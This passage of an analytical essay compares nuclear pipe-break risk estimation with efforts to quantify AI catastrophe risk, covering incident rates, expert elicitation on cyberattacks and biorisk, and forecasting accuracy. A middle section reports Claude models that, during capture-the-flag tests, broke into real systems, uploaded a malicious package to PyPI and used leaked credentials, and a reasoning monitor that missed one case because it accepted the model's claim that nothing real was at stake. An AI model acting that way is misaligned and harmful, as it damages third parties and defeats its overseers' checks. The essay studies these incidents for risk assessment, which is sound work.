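|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 40 | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 10 | 0.13 |
| Model-years | 100 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 50 | 0.25 |
| Agent sessions | 1.1 billion | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | 4.5 |

All three rows use the same record of no catastrophes, but the last result is 36 times the first because of growth. For a hundred US reactors with 2,647 reactor-years of operation, the formula gives 0.02 Category 1 breaks. Counting welds instead of reactors would hardly change that result, because the numbers of reactors and welds are both nearly constant.

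None of the three results is a credible forecast. They mostly reflect the half event, and their 95 percent upper limits are six times as high. Using real counts doesn't help much. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years. Thirty models without a catastrophe would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one in ten causes one.

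Converting failure rates between units can introduce errors, even for a mature industry such as aviation. Murray and colleagues equate the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours with one every 114,155 aircraft-years. That is a billion divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes that planes fly continuously. For planes that fly 3,000 hours a year, the limit would be one failure every 333,000 aircraft-years or so.

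The best unit of exposure depends on how the catastrophe would happen, which is itself a matter of judgment. If a single careless agent could cause it, sessions are a reasonable choice. If the cause is a flaw from training, every session of that model shares the flaw, and another million sessions add little evidence. Similarly, the five cracks that inspectors found in one day at a Brunswick reactor weren't five independent events. For deliberate misuse, the number of people attempting it matters more than the number of models.

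### Break-ins during tests as precursors

AI developers had events in 2026 that look like precursors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyzed four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where the task is to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems.

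Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

The rate of such events again depends on the denominator. In July Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in seven runs, or about 1.5 in 100 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower. The first figure is more useful because it covers only runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The second search also covered many tests and training runs unrelated to hacking, and its first stage flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts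 for closer review. The rate also depends on the model. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent.

The count is also incomplete, as the pipe databases were. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during British government tests, where the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

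It is also unclear what kind of accident these incidents are precursors to. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. But the models kept to their assigned task, worked alone and didn't hide what they had done. The incidents are therefore better evidence about agents doing damage in pursuit of a task than about AI systems escaping human control to pursue their own goals. Similarly, cracks in small nozzles were weak evidence about a whole reactor vessel breaking open.

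### The chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe

With four incidents and no catastrophe, the Jeffreys prior gives a conditional probability of ½ ÷ 5, or 10 percent, that an incident becomes a catastrophe. There is no reason to believe that number, and multiplying it by the incident rate only reproduces the zero-event estimate, as it did with leaks and breaks.

The pipe analysts used pipe diameter to extend their estimates beyond the service data, since a detectable crack takes up a smaller share of a large pipe. No one has found a comparable measurement of AI incidents that has a known relationship to the chance of mass deaths.

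Anthropic came closer with simulation, restarting its models from points partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. One internal research model had stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. The harmless ending was therefore partly luck, which a count of incidents would not show. Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic strengthened the clues that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

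These reruns resemble probabilistic fracture mechanics and share its main limitation of covering the early steps much better than the late ones. They show how readily a model attacks, but not how far a malicious package would spread or how quickly other people would contain it. In the simulated replications, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

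Another approach is to estimate how often each safeguard fails, as a plant risk model does. Anthropic found that one set of cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and another would have blocked two. However, a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing real was at stake. If two safeguards each miss one attack in ten, the share of attacks that gets past both is one in a hundred when their failures are independent, but up to one in ten when both accept the same false argument.

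All of these methods can narrow the estimates for parts of the conditional probability. Experts still have to estimate how likely a serious break-in is to lead to a catastrophe, which for AI is a much larger extrapolation than from a leak to a broken pipe.

### Estimates that expire within months

The NRC recommended using its 25-year estimates for another 15 years, and even the wave of cracking in boiling water reactors took years to build up and pass.

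AI capabilities have changed faster. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The institute had already observed rapid advances up to February.

Such results don't directly show how much danger real companies face, because the institute's simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The size of a jump also depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that success on easy challenges rose from 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for its GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Still, once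 Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack, any estimate that assumed no model could do so was out of date.

One solution is to ask experts for the risk at each level of capability instead of the risk in a given year. Their answers form a curve, and when a better model appears, users read the risk from a different point on it. Murray and colleagues propose measuring capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. However, the curve ends at the hardest task in the benchmark, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from models that have solved every task.

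### Asking experts about AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has used deceptive emails to get into a large company's systems and now has to create and install malware. The researchers, mostly from the organization SaferAI, told the experts that such a group succeeds 25 percent of the time without AI. They then presented five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve each one. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its LLM could solve.

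The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two for misinterpreting the question. The estimates were 30 to 35 percent with the LLMs of the time and 40 to 65 percent with an LLM that could solve the whole benchmark.

The experts had worked in two separate groups. These averages come from the published answers of the five experts who estimated both tasks:

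| Estimate | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task, after discussion | 28% | 25.5% | 2.5 |
| Fourth task, before discussion | 52% | 33.5% | 18 |
| Fourth task, after discussion | 58% | 33% | 25 |

Like the pipe panel, the five experts nearly agreed about the mild case and disagreed about the severe one. On the fourth task, discussion brought the answers within each group closer together and moved the two groups further apart. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a capable LLM. Group B thought that neat exercises are weak evidence about the messy work of building real malware. Five people are a small sample, but the result supports the NRC's decision to interview its panelists separately. Five answers based on two lines of argument also provide less information than five independent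 answers.

The participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the LLM could solve the task once or every time. The NRC adopted a fully specified base case after its own pilot, and one would work just as well here.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

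- expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. These nine gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. For all nine models, the researchers had an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts.

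For the ransomware model, the human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100 percent. One expert gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The LLM's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its other quantities were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the human and LLM estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

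In two of the nine models, the LLM's answers implied that attackers using the AI of the time would do less damage than attackers without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the LLM's prediction that AI tools would hinder some attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. As with the pipe experts' error factors, a shorter upper tail lowers the mean even if the middle estimate stays the same, so part of the apparent drop in damage reflects the shape of the ranges rather than any effect of AI.

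Correlation also matters more here than it did for pipes. The NRC's team added components, so correlation didn't change the mean, whereas the cyberattack models multiply factors. If two lognormal factors each have an error factor of 10, the mean of their product is about 7 times the product of their medians when the errors are independent, and about 50 times when they are perfectly correlated. Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together when they sample, which preserves some of the correlation, but they acknowledge that they don't model the tendency of easier attacks to draw more attackers.

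### Biological risk and forecasters' accuracy

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The question was how likely it is that humans will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the experts' median answers:

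| Condition | Probability in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures that stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The middle two answers are hard to reconcile, because letting half of all non-experts make a live virus sounds considerably worse than a high test score but received a slightly lower probability.

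Most participants expected the test result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had achieved it by April 2025. If the experts' forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have been 1.5 percent. But a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, again found a median of 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader event. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison only suggests that people may react less to a new capability than they predict they will.

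Parry and colleagues mainly tested the accuracy of forecasts. They asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomized trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Half of the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use LLMs.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
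| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five and four people, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from LLMs. But it shows that the typical forecast, which implied about 21 successes in the LLM group, was far too high.

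When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The trial had replaced a guess about laboratory skill with a measurement, but the forecasters still had to judge how that skill affected the risk of an outbreak, just as the 2025 pipe update relied on judgment for the chance that a crack becomes a break.

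The forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated practical help. These two errors would partly cancel in a model that multiplies the steps, though nobody could have known that beforehand. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which forecasts of AI progress were also too low. The tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and subject experts had given them 24.6 percent.

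Such questions could serve as the seed questions that performance weighting needs. There are many more of them for AI than there were for pipes, because new test results appear constantly. But skill at answering them may not carry over to estimating catastrophic risks. In the tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on the risk of human extinction or similar disasters by 2100, so weighting by accuracy would probably have moved the group's estimate very little. In the outbreak survey, the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory results had a median of 0.18 percent, not far from everyone else's.

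### Spread and averaging compared with the pipe panel

The middle half of the 77 outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200. For the largest PWR breaks, the middle seven of the nine panelists' medians were within a factor of 100 of each other. Leaving out the extremes, the forecasters therefore disagreed about an outbreak in 2028 at least as much as the panelists did about a break that might happen once in a billion years.

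The NRC's summary estimates combine answers with geometric means, the cyberattack models use an equal-weight mixture, and the biological studies report medians. A median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. The quartiles of the 77 forecasts imply an arithmetic mean of at least 0.33 percent, and it could be much higher. A single answer of 50 percent would contribute 0.65 percentage points to the mean, but its size would not affect the median. A geometric mean has a different weakness in such surveys, because a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

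Calculating an expected loss requires a mean, as plant risk models do. Both biological studies found a median of 0.3 percent, so multiplying that figure by a number of deaths doesn't give the panel's expected loss.

### Whether to put numbers on AI catastrophe

Murray and colleagues argue that giving numbers makes forecasters' assumptions visible. Almost any outcome fits a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, whereas a forecast of ten times the damage can be proved wrong. Their pilot supports this. Groups A and B could both have agreed that LLMs help criminals, but their percentages showed that one group expected about four times as much help as the other. In the laboratory trial, written forecasts also made it possible to see who had been wrong and by how much.

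The opposing view is that an estimate can only be as good as the causal model behind it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of published research, argues that a confident answer requires both a sound theoretical threat model and a robust way to test it, and finds that existing studies are often speculative or methodologically immature. The cyberattack models multiply the probabilities of listed steps and, for simplicity, make no allowance for unlisted routes. They could therefore omit the main cause of an event, just as Chapman's hot-leg calculation omitted stress corrosion.

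Checks on these models are still weak. In one check, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities before giving them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That shows the reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact cyberattack figures.

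Catastrophes are too rare for analysts to test estimates of their frequency by waiting for outcomes. If the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic is either 0.3 or 1.5 percent, it would take about 250 years without one to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. Analysts can usefully update their numerical estimates only with evidence from intermediate steps, such as laboratory trials, attack success rates and incidents.

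This evidence strongly supports estimating those intermediate steps numerically, but gives only weak support for putting a number on the final probability of catastrophe. A regulator who set a limit of 0.1 percent a year could accept or reject the same model depending on which forecaster or which average they used. The wide range can still help with some decisions. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, the quartiles of 0.005 and 1 percent correspond to 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. A safeguard that is worth its cost at 5 expected deaths is also worth it at 1,000, but the case for one that is worth its cost only near 1,000 depends on an estimate that nobody has been able to check.

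### Practices an AI panel could copy

Several of the NRC's practices don't require a long record of accidents. A panel on AI risks could specify its scenarios in full, question experts separately, check their numbers against their reasons, and keep each expert's total. It could also ask for changes relative to a base case, as the studies of cyberattacks and epidemics do. Testing a decision under several averaging rules would take almost no effort.

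AI has no counterpart to the large, slowly changing fleet of reactors, or to a tested relationship between the size of an event and its frequency. AI developers also cannot assume, as the pipe panel did, that operation will continue much as before. The NRC's commissioners wanted new estimates every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI. It would be sensible to make new estimates after each large jump in capability, which in 2026 meant every few months.

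Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the subject being modeled. A panel that handled nine models one after another might need most of a year, and its first estimates could be out of date by the end. LLMs can answer the same questions far faster, but in the one cyberattack model where researchers compared them with people, the LLMs estimated a much lower added risk. Nobody yet knows which estimates were more accurate.
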